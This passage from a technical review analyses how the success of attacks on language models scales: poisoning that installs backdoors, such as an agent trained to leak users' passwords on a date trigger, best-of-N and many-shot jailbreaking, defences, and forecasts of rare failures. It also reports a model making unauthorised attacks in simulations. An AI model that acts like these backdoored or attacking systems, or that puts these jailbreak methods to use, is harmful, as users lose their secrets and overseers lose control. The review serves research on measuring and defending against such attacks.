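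Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues reported a sharper threshold in *SilentCall* (2026). They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as a software agent that secretly sent out a user's passwords and keys once the date reached a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of the prompts containing the trigger.

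No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, while success was common from about 1,000 upward. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than the poisoned share, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Poisoning installed a backdoor in 22 of 48 runs with a share of 25–35%, but in only 6 of 17 with a share of 35–45%.

The threshold was far higher than the few dozen examples needed in the other fine-tuning studies. This backdoor was more complicated, because the agent had to detect the date and add a hidden action to its normal work. But the studies also used different models and training settings, so complexity may not fully explain the difference.

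### Whether the 90% cut-off creates the step

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples determines whether a backdoor installs, but not how strong it is once installed. The second part follows largely from their definition, under which every installed backdoor has a success rate between 90% and 100%, so its strength has little room to vary.

The cut-off hides how much success rates varied between runs in one setting. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four seeds gave success rates of 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Under the cut-off, the first two runs count as successes and the other two as failures. With a cut-off of 80%, three would have counted as successes. Either way, the run at 23.1% counts as a failure, even though an agent that leaks passwords almost a quarter of the time is dangerous.

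The same rule would make the gradual rise in Lelle's averages look like a sudden jump, from no backdoor at 22 examples to a complete one at 23.

But the cut-off probably doesn't explain everything in the 161 runs. The gap between 23.1% and 99.7% is real, and it appeared between runs with the same data and almost the same training loss. Models trained with different random seeds can also split into groups on ordinary capabilities. A larger dose may therefore mainly raise the chance that a run ends in the successful group, and only partly strengthen the backdoor within each run.

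Testing this would require running many more seeds at each dose and reporting both the average success rate and the share of runs with a success rate above 90%. Pallakonda and colleagues used up to four seeds per setting and declined to estimate each setting's probability of installation. If two of four runs succeed, the true probability could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

### How a moving dose threshold can imitate emergence

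Lelle also tested a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The attack needed no more than 15 poisoned examples to work reliably on this model, compared with at least 23 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With only 5 examples, it succeeded 58% of the time on the larger model and never on the smaller one.

Whether model size appears to matter depends on the number of poisoned examples. A researcher who tested both models with 5 examples would conclude that the vulnerability appears somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. With 25 examples, the attack works almost every time on both models, so the researcher would conclude that size doesn't matter.

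The following invented example extends this to four models. The dose that gives a 50% success rate falls by about 30% from each model to the next. Doubling the dose multiplies the odds of success by 128, about as steep a rise as Lelle measured.

| Model, smallest to largest | Dose for 50% success | ASR with 10 examples | ASR with 20 examples | ASR with 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 50% |
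| B | 28 | under 0.1% | 9% | 92% |
| C | 20 | 0.8% | 50% | 99% |
| D | 14 | 9% | 92% | over 99% |

The number of poisoned examples needed to make a model vulnerable falls steadily as models grow, with no sudden change at any size. With 20 examples, the vulnerability seems to emerge around model C, but with 10, all four models look fairly safe, and with 40, even the smallest is vulnerable. A tester who measured the number needed for models A, B and C could forecast it for model D.

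Souly and colleagues' main result could be compatible with the studies that found an effect of size. The number of poisoned documents required may have been between 100 and 250 for every model they tested. It could then have fallen from, say, 220 for the smallest model to 130 for the largest, and 250 documents would still have worked on every model and 100 on none. Testing more doses between 100 and 250 would show whether the required number is constant or changes with model size.

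### What the poisoned share still affects

A backdoor also has to stay hidden, and this does depend on the balance of clean and poisoned examples. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, when poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors appeared on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. With 795 clean examples, the typical installed backdoor appeared on 94% of prompts without the trigger, so a user would notice it almost immediately. Extra clean data therefore made the attack harder to detect but didn't prevent it.

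The share also affects how much poisoning damages a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. They didn't plant a backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, followed an approximate power law in the poisoned share, ε:

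Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Damage, measured on a continuous metric, changes smoothly with the poisoned share, with no threshold dose. If the exponent a were 1, halving the poisoned share would halve the damage, and if it were 2, the damage would fall to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that a should normally be 2 when training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Their measured values were not whole numbers, so they looked for a reason why training might not respond smoothly.

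They propose that rare examples carry much of the useful information in the data. A learning method that limits the influence of extreme examples loses some of that information, but without the limit, poison has more influence. In a simplified model, a depends on the amount of data relative to the number of quantities to learn. Under one assumption about how common extreme examples are, a is 0.6 when the data grows in proportion to the number of quantities and about 1.33 when data is plentiful. A forecast based on one case would therefore fail in the other.

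In their language models, both C and a increased with model size. A larger C means more damage when the poisoned share is high, but a larger a means the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. Heavy poisoning could therefore damage a larger model more than a smaller one, while light poisoning could damage it less.

### Abrupt changes during training

A backdoor can also appear suddenly during training. When Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on fully poisoned batches, the language switch worked reliably after about four batches, whether they started a quarter, half or almost all of the way through the model's original training. The full run has 143,000 batches, so the change would look instantaneous on a graph of the whole run, but like another steep dose curve if measured batch by batch.

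In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor was barely visible after pretraining and appeared once the model had been trained on example conversations. The model had already learned the backdoor from the poisoned text, but it had not yet learned the conversation format in which the researchers tested it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore miss a backdoor that later training on clean data would bring out.

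Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, found a sharp change during fine-tuning. They trained models on narrow sets of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, and the models began to behave badly on unrelated questions too. Within a short span of steps, training began changing the model in a sharply different direction, and they linked this turn to the start of the broader misbehaviour. This is better evidence of a real transition than a jump in a success rate, because the change also appears inside the model. But it happened over training steps, each of which exposed the model to more harmful examples, so it doesn't show that such misbehaviour appears at a particular model size.

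## How attack success grows with repeated attempts and longer prompts

Most attackers cannot change a model's training data, but they can choose how much effort to put into attacking the finished model. When researchers hold the model fixed and vary that effort, the results are much more regular than when they vary the model. Howe and colleagues found this for the attacker's compute, and *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* describes a similar relationship for four kinds of jailbreak, with success rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Attackers can also try again or write a longer prompt, neither of which requires special tools.

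### Trying the same request many times

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker. For each of 159 harmful requests, they sent a model small random variations until it gave a harmful reply or they had made 10,000 attempts. People checked the replies that an automated judge had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once without changes, 41% within 100 varied attempts and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 89% within 10,000.

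When the researchers sent the successful variations again, the models gave harmful replies only about 30% of the time. The attack works mainly because the outcome of each attempt is highly random, so repeated attempts give it more chances to succeed.

Success followed a simple formula, in which N is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants:

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The ASR is the share of requests for which at least one of the N attempts works. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while a varied a lot. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −ln(ASR) was 0.89 at 100 attempts and 0.25 at 10,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.28, so every tenfold increase in attempts almost halves −ln(ASR). This power law gives an ASR of 62% at 1,000 attempts and 88% at 100,000.

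Hughes and colleagues also fitted the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Similar forecasts for attacks using images and audio were off by 6.3 and 2.5 points. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models on which attacks ended up succeeding most often.

### Where the power law comes from

Attack success grows more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if all the requests were equally hard. In that case, if 41% of them succeeded within 100 attempts, 99.5% should have succeeded within 1,000. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22% had still not succeeded after 10,000.

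Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow growth to differences between requests. (Schaeffer also led the 2023 study of emergent abilities.) Suppose that each attempt at a particular request succeeds with probability p. The chance that k independent attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^k ≈ e^(−pk)

This falls exponentially, and the data from Hughes and colleagues show the same exponential fall for individual requests. A test set, however, averages over requests with different values of p. If f(p) is the density of those values, then

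average failure after k attempts = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only requests with a very small p contribute much, so the result depends on the shape of f near zero. Suppose that f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) there. Replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−pk) and substituting u = pk gives

average failure after k attempts ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

The remaining integral, from zero to infinity, is the constant Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function. Average failure therefore falls as k^(−b), even though failure on each request falls exponentially. The requests on which all k attempts fail are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and with this density their share is proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions average failure follows a power law only if the density has this form near zero.

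The derivation applies to the failure rate, whereas Hughes and colleagues fitted −ln(ASR). The two are almost equal once most requests have succeeded, but at a success rate of 41% the failure rate is 0.59 and −ln(ASR) is 0.89. The derivation therefore explains the later part of the curve better than the beginning.

A hypothetical test set illustrates the effect of repeated attempts. Half of its requests succeed on 10% of attempts, a quarter on 1%, an eighth on 0.1%, a sixteenth on 0.01% and the last sixteenth on 0.001%. The table shows the share of requests in each group that have still not succeeded after repeated attempts.

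| Attempts | 10% group | 1% group | 0.1% group | 0.01% group | 0.001% group | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 65% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 99% | over 99% | 33% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 16% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 8% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% | 2.3% |

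Up to 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the attack succeed on one more group of requests and halves the share of all requests on which it still fails. This share follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3. Beyond that point, the test set has no harder requests left, and the failure rate starts to fall much faster. After a million attempts, it would be about 0.0003%.

Schaeffer and colleagues give this kind of explanation for why the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. The attack could break that model on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of extremely hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

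Because the curve depends on how per-attempt rates vary between requests, researchers can forecast it by estimating that variation. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assumed that the rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters. One of these, α, becomes the exponent. To predict success at N attempts from a smaller number n, they used

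ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. Feng and colleagues tested this forecasting method on twelve combinations of attack, target model and judge. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.0 points. That method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

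They also found that which attack works better can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method was less successful than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

### Whether the power law holds at high effort

In the invented test set, the power law ends when the hardest requests run out. Researchers disagree about whether the faster growth in real tests has the same cause or comes from some property of the model under attack.

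Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled replies from Llama and OLMo models, with and without an adversarial string added to the request. They call the added string a prompt injection, but since the attacker writes the whole prompt, the attack is a jailbreak in the usual sense. Without the string, failure fell as a power of the number of attempts. With stronger strings, it fell faster:

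average failure after k attempts ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

In their theory, μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the power law continues. But a strong attack may give even the safest requests some minimum success rate, and then the exponential factor e^(−μk) eventually dominates. With a minimum of 0.1% per attempt, this factor would be 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and less than 0.0001 after 10,000.

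Halder and colleagues argue that how attack success grows depends on the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Attack success clearly departed from a power law on Llama 3.2 3B but stayed close to one on a more capable OpenAI model. This fits their argument, but comparing two models from different developers can't show whether size caused the difference.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) disputes both the power law and the explanation for why it ends. The paper tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to their internal representations of 400 harmful requests. For the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models, it extended the test to 10,000 variations of each request. The exponent never settled, rising from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred.

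Biroli explains this by proposing that the per-attempt rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. This distribution falls off faster than any power of p near zero, so the exponent keeps rising, roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Biroli fitted the distribution to the first 100 attempts and used it to predict the share of requests that would still not have succeeded after up to 10,000 attempts. These predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta distribution used by Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller model and almost 2 for the larger.

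A rising exponent would also explain two oddities in the earlier results. Hughes and colleagues noticed that attack success on GPT-4o grew slightly faster than a power law predicts, and that their forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. But most of their data come from the range where attacks on more than a tenth of requests have still failed, and the competing formulas are hard to tell apart in that range.

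Biroli argues that the switch to exponential growth comes from the size of the test set. Once the attacker has made enough attempts to break even the hardest request in the set, almost all the remaining failures come from that one request, and the chance of failure on a single request falls exponentially with more attempts. Biroli tested this on random subsets of the 400 requests and found that the switch came later in larger subsets.

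Everyone involved accepts that failure on a single request falls exponentially. They disagree about how the per-attempt rates of the hardest requests are distributed.

| Per-attempt rates near zero | Average failure over unlimited requests | Effect of adding requests to a test |
|---|---|---|
| Density follows a power of p | Power law with a fixed exponent | Exponential fall starts later |
| Log-normal | Exponent keeps rising | Exponential fall starts later |
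| No rates below some minimum | Exponential in the end | Exponential fall starts at about the same point |

The last column suggests that running Halder and colleagues' attacks on a much larger set of requests could settle the matter. Biroli's subsets don't settle it, because the noise was a weak attack, tuned to succeed in about 1–5% of attempts. A stronger attack could still create a minimum.

The difference should be large enough to measure. If Biroli's fit for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is right, the hardest of 400 requests should succeed about once in 15,000 attempts, and the hardest of 40,000 about once in 130,000. If success rates instead have a minimum well above these, the hardest requests in the two sets should succeed about equally often. The tester would need several times that many attempts on the hardest requests to estimate their rates well.

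People would also have to check the replies, because a judge's false alarms alone can create a minimum. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies to every request. After 1,000 attempts, each request has a 99% chance of counting as broken, even if the model never gave a harmful reply. In Biroli's human check of replies from the 3-billion-parameter model, only 14% of those the main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those a stricter judge flagged. For the same language model, the exponential fall began at about 100 attempts with the main judge, while Biroli's mathematical model places its start at about 20,000 with the stricter one. Halder and colleagues also relied on an automated judge.

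This dispute matters to a developer who wants to know how many requests will still be safe after a million attempts, because the three distributions lead to very different estimates. For an attacker who wants the answer to one particular request, only that request's own success rate matters.

### Putting more examples in the prompt

Repeating a request gives the attacker more chances without changing the odds that any one attempt succeeds. Many-shot jailbreaking raises those odds by putting examples of bad behaviour in the prompt, because the model continues the pattern. It relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

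Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), found that five examples in the prompt had no effect on Claude 2.0 but 256 worked consistently. On a test of whether a model agrees with statements typical of a psychopath, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers of all five models tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

That looks like a threshold, but the researchers also measured the probability that the models gave to harmful replies. On average, it followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

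−ln P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

The table uses invented values, with C = 16, α = 0.5 and K = 0.

| Examples in the prompt | −ln P | Probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 61% |

An evaluator who counted harmful replies would probably see no problem at 4 examples and a serious one at 256. Measuring probabilities instead would have let them predict the problem from the first two rows, provided K really was zero.

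This power law probably has a different cause from the one for repeated attempts, which comes from mixing easy and hard requests. Anil and colleagues found similar curves when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. They suspect that the attack relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to block without making the model less useful.

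The exact formula is also uncertain here. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each example shifts the model's estimate of which behaviour the prompt calls for. In the simplest version, every example multiplies the odds of the harmful behaviour by the same amount. If the odds start at 1 to 10,000 and double with each example, the probability is 9% after 10 examples and 93% after 17. The log-odds rise in a straight line, although the percentages appear to jump suddenly. On seven models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this formula and the power law fitted about equally well. A good fit therefore doesn't establish the mechanism, and it is little evidence of what happens with prompts much longer than those tested.

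Anil and colleagues compared several sizes of Claude 2.0 and found that larger models tended to need fewer examples. The larger models learned faster from the prompt, so their curves had larger exponents. In the invented case above, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would reduce the number of examples needed for a 37% probability from 256 to about 100. The Claude 2.0 comparison is some of the clearest evidence that a useful ability, in this case learning from the prompt, can make larger models easier to attack.

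The link between size and exponent may not be general, though. In an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues fitted results on a truthfulness test and a mathematics test with a formula in which size changed the height of the curve but not the exponent. The same formula did not fit results on the psychopathy test. They also label the Claude 2.0 models only from "tiny" to "huge", so nobody outside Anthropic can plot the exponents against parameter count.

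### What defences do to the curve

A defence can raise the starting point of a many-shot curve, C, or reduce its exponent, α. The exponent matters more when prompts are long. With the invented values, an attack needs 256 examples to reach a 37% chance of success. Doubling C raises that to 1,024, which an attacker could still manage if the model accepts long enough prompts. Halving α instead raises it to about 65,000.

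Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, and even training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples, made the attack harder to start but did not reduce the exponent. A warning placed before and after the attacker's text worked better, cutting the success rate from 61% to 2% in one test with 205 examples. They did not measure how much the warning would affect normal use.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) showed in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training can change the exponent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, including many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. They also tested a filter that removes the markers an attacker can use to make invented dialogue look like a real conversation. The filter flattened the curve on three of four test sets, and training flattened it further. After training, extra examples no longer made the harmful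 reply more likely on three of the four sets, and the model refused fewer harmless requests.

The training may have worked better because it included much longer attacks, with up to 65 examples. But Ackerman and Panickssery tested only one fairly small model, with at most 48 examples. On the fourth test set, the harmful reply still became more likely as the prompt grew, and they estimated that the attack would start to work at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this safely beyond the model's limit, which they gave as 8,192 tokens. Meta released Llama 3.1 with a limit of 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token prompt would fit.

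Defences may also change the exponent for repeated attempts. In an online discussion of *Best of N Jailbreaking*, one participant pointed out that the curve for a Llama 3 model had a somewhat different slope after circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts the internal states behind harmful replies. The comparison is rough because the undefended model did not follow a power law.

### What effort curves imply about larger models

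Attack success grows smoothly with repeated attempts mostly because of arithmetic, and this doesn't limit how much the success rate per attempt can change from one model to the next. If that rate were 0.001% at one model size and 1% at the next, success would still rise smoothly with more attempts on either model. This smooth growth is therefore not evidence against capability thresholds.

The smooth curve for many-shot attacks reflects how models learn, but the attacks may still work only above a certain model size. Arora and colleagues trained very small transformers on an artificial language, using about the same training compute for each. Models with one or two layers did not learn from examples in the prompt, while models with three or more layers did, and their performance followed regular curves. An attack that relied on this kind of learning would be impossible on models with fewer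 than three layers. On larger models, its success would grow predictably as the attacker added examples.

Effort curves can reveal differences between model sizes that a low-effort test would hide. Biroli's fitted values imply that a single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time on both the 3- and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat models. After 100 attempts, every attempt would still have failed for about 3% of requests on the smaller model and about 37% on the larger, because the larger model's success rates vary much more between requests. Biroli adjusted the strength of the noise for each model, so these figures don't show that the larger one is safer.

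To forecast how vulnerable a larger model will be from effort curves, a tester would need to know how the curves change with model size. If the exponent and the starting level shift steadily across a model family, the tester can extend both trends. Hughes and colleagues found similar exponents in many models but very different starting levels. Those models came from several developers, so the differences could reflect training as easily as size.

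## What each pattern means for forecasting a safety margin

Developers plan a model's defences before anyone has attacked the finished version, so they have to forecast its vulnerability from older or smaller models. They need to forecast the safety margin, which is the gap between how vulnerable the system is at a stated attack effort and the most vulnerability that is acceptable in its deployment. The margin depends on how many breaches the owner can tolerate, how much effort attackers will probably make, and the attack success rate that testers measure.

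Suppose a company expects attackers to make 100 attempts a year on its email assistant and can accept a 50% chance that at least one works. If the attempts are independent, the highest tolerable success rate per attempt is

1 − 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.69%

If testers measure a rate of 0.1%, it could grow almost sevenfold before reaching the company's limit. This margin depends just as much on the estimate of attack effort. If attackers made 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the tolerable rate would be 0.07%, and the assistant would already exceed it.

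The margin can also be measured in money. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, so neither has any margin against an attacker willing to spend $1,000. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have a margin of at least fourteenfold, though only against the attacks FAR.AI tried.

### An invented forecast and two ways it can fail

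Suppose an attack's success rate per attempt has doubled with each generation of the assistant, from 0.1% to 0.2% to 0.4%. The obvious forecast for the next generation is 0.8%.

| Generation | Success rate per attempt | Chance of a breach in 100 attempts | Tolerable rate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 10% | 6.9 |
| Second | 0.2% | 18% | 3.5 |
| Third | 0.4% | 33% | 1.7 |
| Fourth (forecast) | 0.8% | 55% | 0.9 |

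All of the company's assistants so far have stayed within its limit, but the next one is forecast to exceed it. The company can use the time to improve its defences or give the new assistant access to fewer files.

The forecast fails if the fourth model gains an ability that opens a new attack. Suppose it is the first model that can read a certain code, and requests in that code succeed 5% of the time. The chance of a breach in 100 attempts is then over 99%, instead of the forecast 55%. More careful testing of the first three models would not have helped, because the coded attack never worked on them.

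If the developer improves the training, the forecast overestimates the risk. For example, if the fourth model's success rate is 0.05%, the chance of a breach is about 5%, and a company that delayed the release because of the forecast did so unnecessarily.

### Intervals for smooth trends

If vulnerability changes smoothly, extrapolation is the right method, but a single predicted number doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. Suppose testers made 10,000 attempts on each of the first three models and saw 10, 20 and 40 successes. Accounting only for chance variation in those counts, the 95% interval for the attack success rate on the fourth model is about 0.4% to 1.5%, which means a 36% to 77% chance of a breach.

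That interval assumes the trend is a straight line in log-odds, which may not hold. In published attack studies, lines drawn through the results for two or three smaller models have missed the next size by about 0.5 in log-odds for the rare backdoor trigger in Qwen3, 1.2 for disguised requests to Qwen2.5, and more than 2 for the attacks that the JailBound study optimised against Qwen2.5. A miss of up to 1.2 in either direction could put the fourth assistant between 0.24% and 2.6%, and its chance of a breach between 22% and 93%.

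Even with an interval that wide, the company can be fairly sure that the fourth model won't be as safe as the first. It can also test its forecasts by setting aside the newest model's result, predicting it from the older models' results and measuring the error. After several generations of models, these errors are a better guide to how wide the interval should be than any formula.

Prediction intervals for ordinary abilities can be about as reliable as stated. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict a model's later scores on 66 tasks from the first fifth of its training run. The network's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the true scores. Two standard formulas had errors about four times as large on model families with different designs and training data as on new runs of familiar models, even though the researchers had supplied the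 exact loss in advance. A developer who has changed the training recipe should therefore trust an old curve much less.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A deployed model may receive billions of prompts, while a safety test contains perhaps a few thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues, tries to close this gap for a single, finished model. For each test prompt, it measures the probability, p, that the model will give a particular harmful reply.

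They then looked at only the ten riskiest prompts. They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the share of prompts, S, that reach each score:

ln S = a × ψ + b

Extending the line predicts how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. In an invented example of the pattern the method assumes, −ln p shrinks by a third whenever prompts become ten times rarer.

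| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Chance of the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.0 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.0 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 | 7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 17% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would reach only the third row, and a tester who sampled one reply per prompt would probably not see the harmful reply. The line predicts that about one prompt in 100,000 will produce that reply 17% of the time.

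The overall risk also depends on the many prompts that each have a small probability of producing a harmful reply. If 100,000 prompts each had a probability of 0.001%, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, which included smaller tests, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both of those figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that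 fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Many of those errors are in estimating the probability of one exact sentence, which is tiny to begin with. The researchers also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled whole replies and looked for a telling keyword. The average error in that test was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that deployment prompts resemble test prompts, but real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. The method predicts what happens when the same model receives more prompts, so it doesn't directly predict how a larger model will behave. A developer could apply it to each model in a series and then extrapolate the fitted lines to a larger model, but that would add a second forecast with its own errors.

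Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the method can fail badly on real prompts. They took messages to chatbots that had been marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

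They trace such failures partly to rare kinds of input. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of including no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion prompts would include about a hundred. If the model's reactions to ordinary prompts carry no information about its reaction to the rare kind, no method can forecast that reaction from ordinary prompts alone. Attacks that nobody has invented yet pose the same problem.

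Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then trained the model so that its results on the test predicted its results in the deployment. They let each prompt's risk influence the training only in the direction that made the model safer, because a model could otherwise become predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about sixtyfold. But the training set included examples of the rare, risky prompts, so the result doesn't show that the method works for kinds of attack missing from training.

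Testers can also deliberately make rare failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that creates an unsafe version of a model, samples harmful replies from it and corrects for how much more likely they have become. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, and each such reply is 1,000 times as likely as in the original, the original's rate is about 0.01%. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 samples from the original to see ten harmful replies. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures can be dangerous.

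All these estimates depend on which prompts the tester expects. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how likely twelve models were to use extreme amounts of computing resources, and the estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts. Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show a similar problem for misbehaviour without an attacker. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with the new model, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found in its simulations that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. These results can both be right because the tasks were different.

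### Early warnings of a new ability

If a vulnerability depends on an ability that the next model might gain, it makes more sense to forecast that ability than to extrapolate the attack's success rate, which may stay at zero until a model has it. For encoded requests, testers can measure how well each model reads harmless text in the same encoding. The share of messages a model understands is also a rough ceiling on the attack's success rate.

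Abilities can be hard to forecast for the same reason as attacks, because small models often score close to zero. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by giving the models hints, such as part of a worked solution. They found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and that more help has much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their formula is

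log-odds of accuracy = β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the three β values are fitted constants.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer, and showing a model half the solution adds 5. A small model with log-odds of −6 would answer 0.25% of questions correctly without help, which would be recorded as zero on most tests. With help, it would answer 27% correctly, and a model trained with ten times the compute would answer 73%. A tester who had those two scores and had measured the effect of hints at several levels could predict that a model with a thousand times the small model's compute would answer half the questions correctly without help.

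Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on a series of models built for studying scaling. They used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 10²³ operations would score on school-level mathematics problems. The true score was 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. A standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it was based on models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across several model families and tests, hints reduced the typical error from 21 points to 4.3.

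This is the most promising method for a developer worried about capability thresholds, because it can forecast what would otherwise look like a sudden jump. But the researchers tested it on mathematics and exam questions, not attacks. A tester could probably adapt it to coded messages by showing the model part of the decoded text. It would be much harder to adapt to an attack that depends on an ability nobody has identified.

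Another approach is to look inside a model for signs that an ability is about to appear. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe (2026), not the Howe who led the robustness study of Pythia models, studied when very small language models learn to continue a repeated sequence, a skill closely linked to learning from examples in a prompt. Before a model gains this skill, it usually develops a component that looks back at the previous token. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random seed, when this component formed predicted almost perfectly which runs would learn the skill first. This gave about 975 training steps' notice, or roughly 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' notice.

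Howe also fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new runs. The predicted intervals contained the true time in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The rule gave no false alarms in the control runs, which could not learn the skill.

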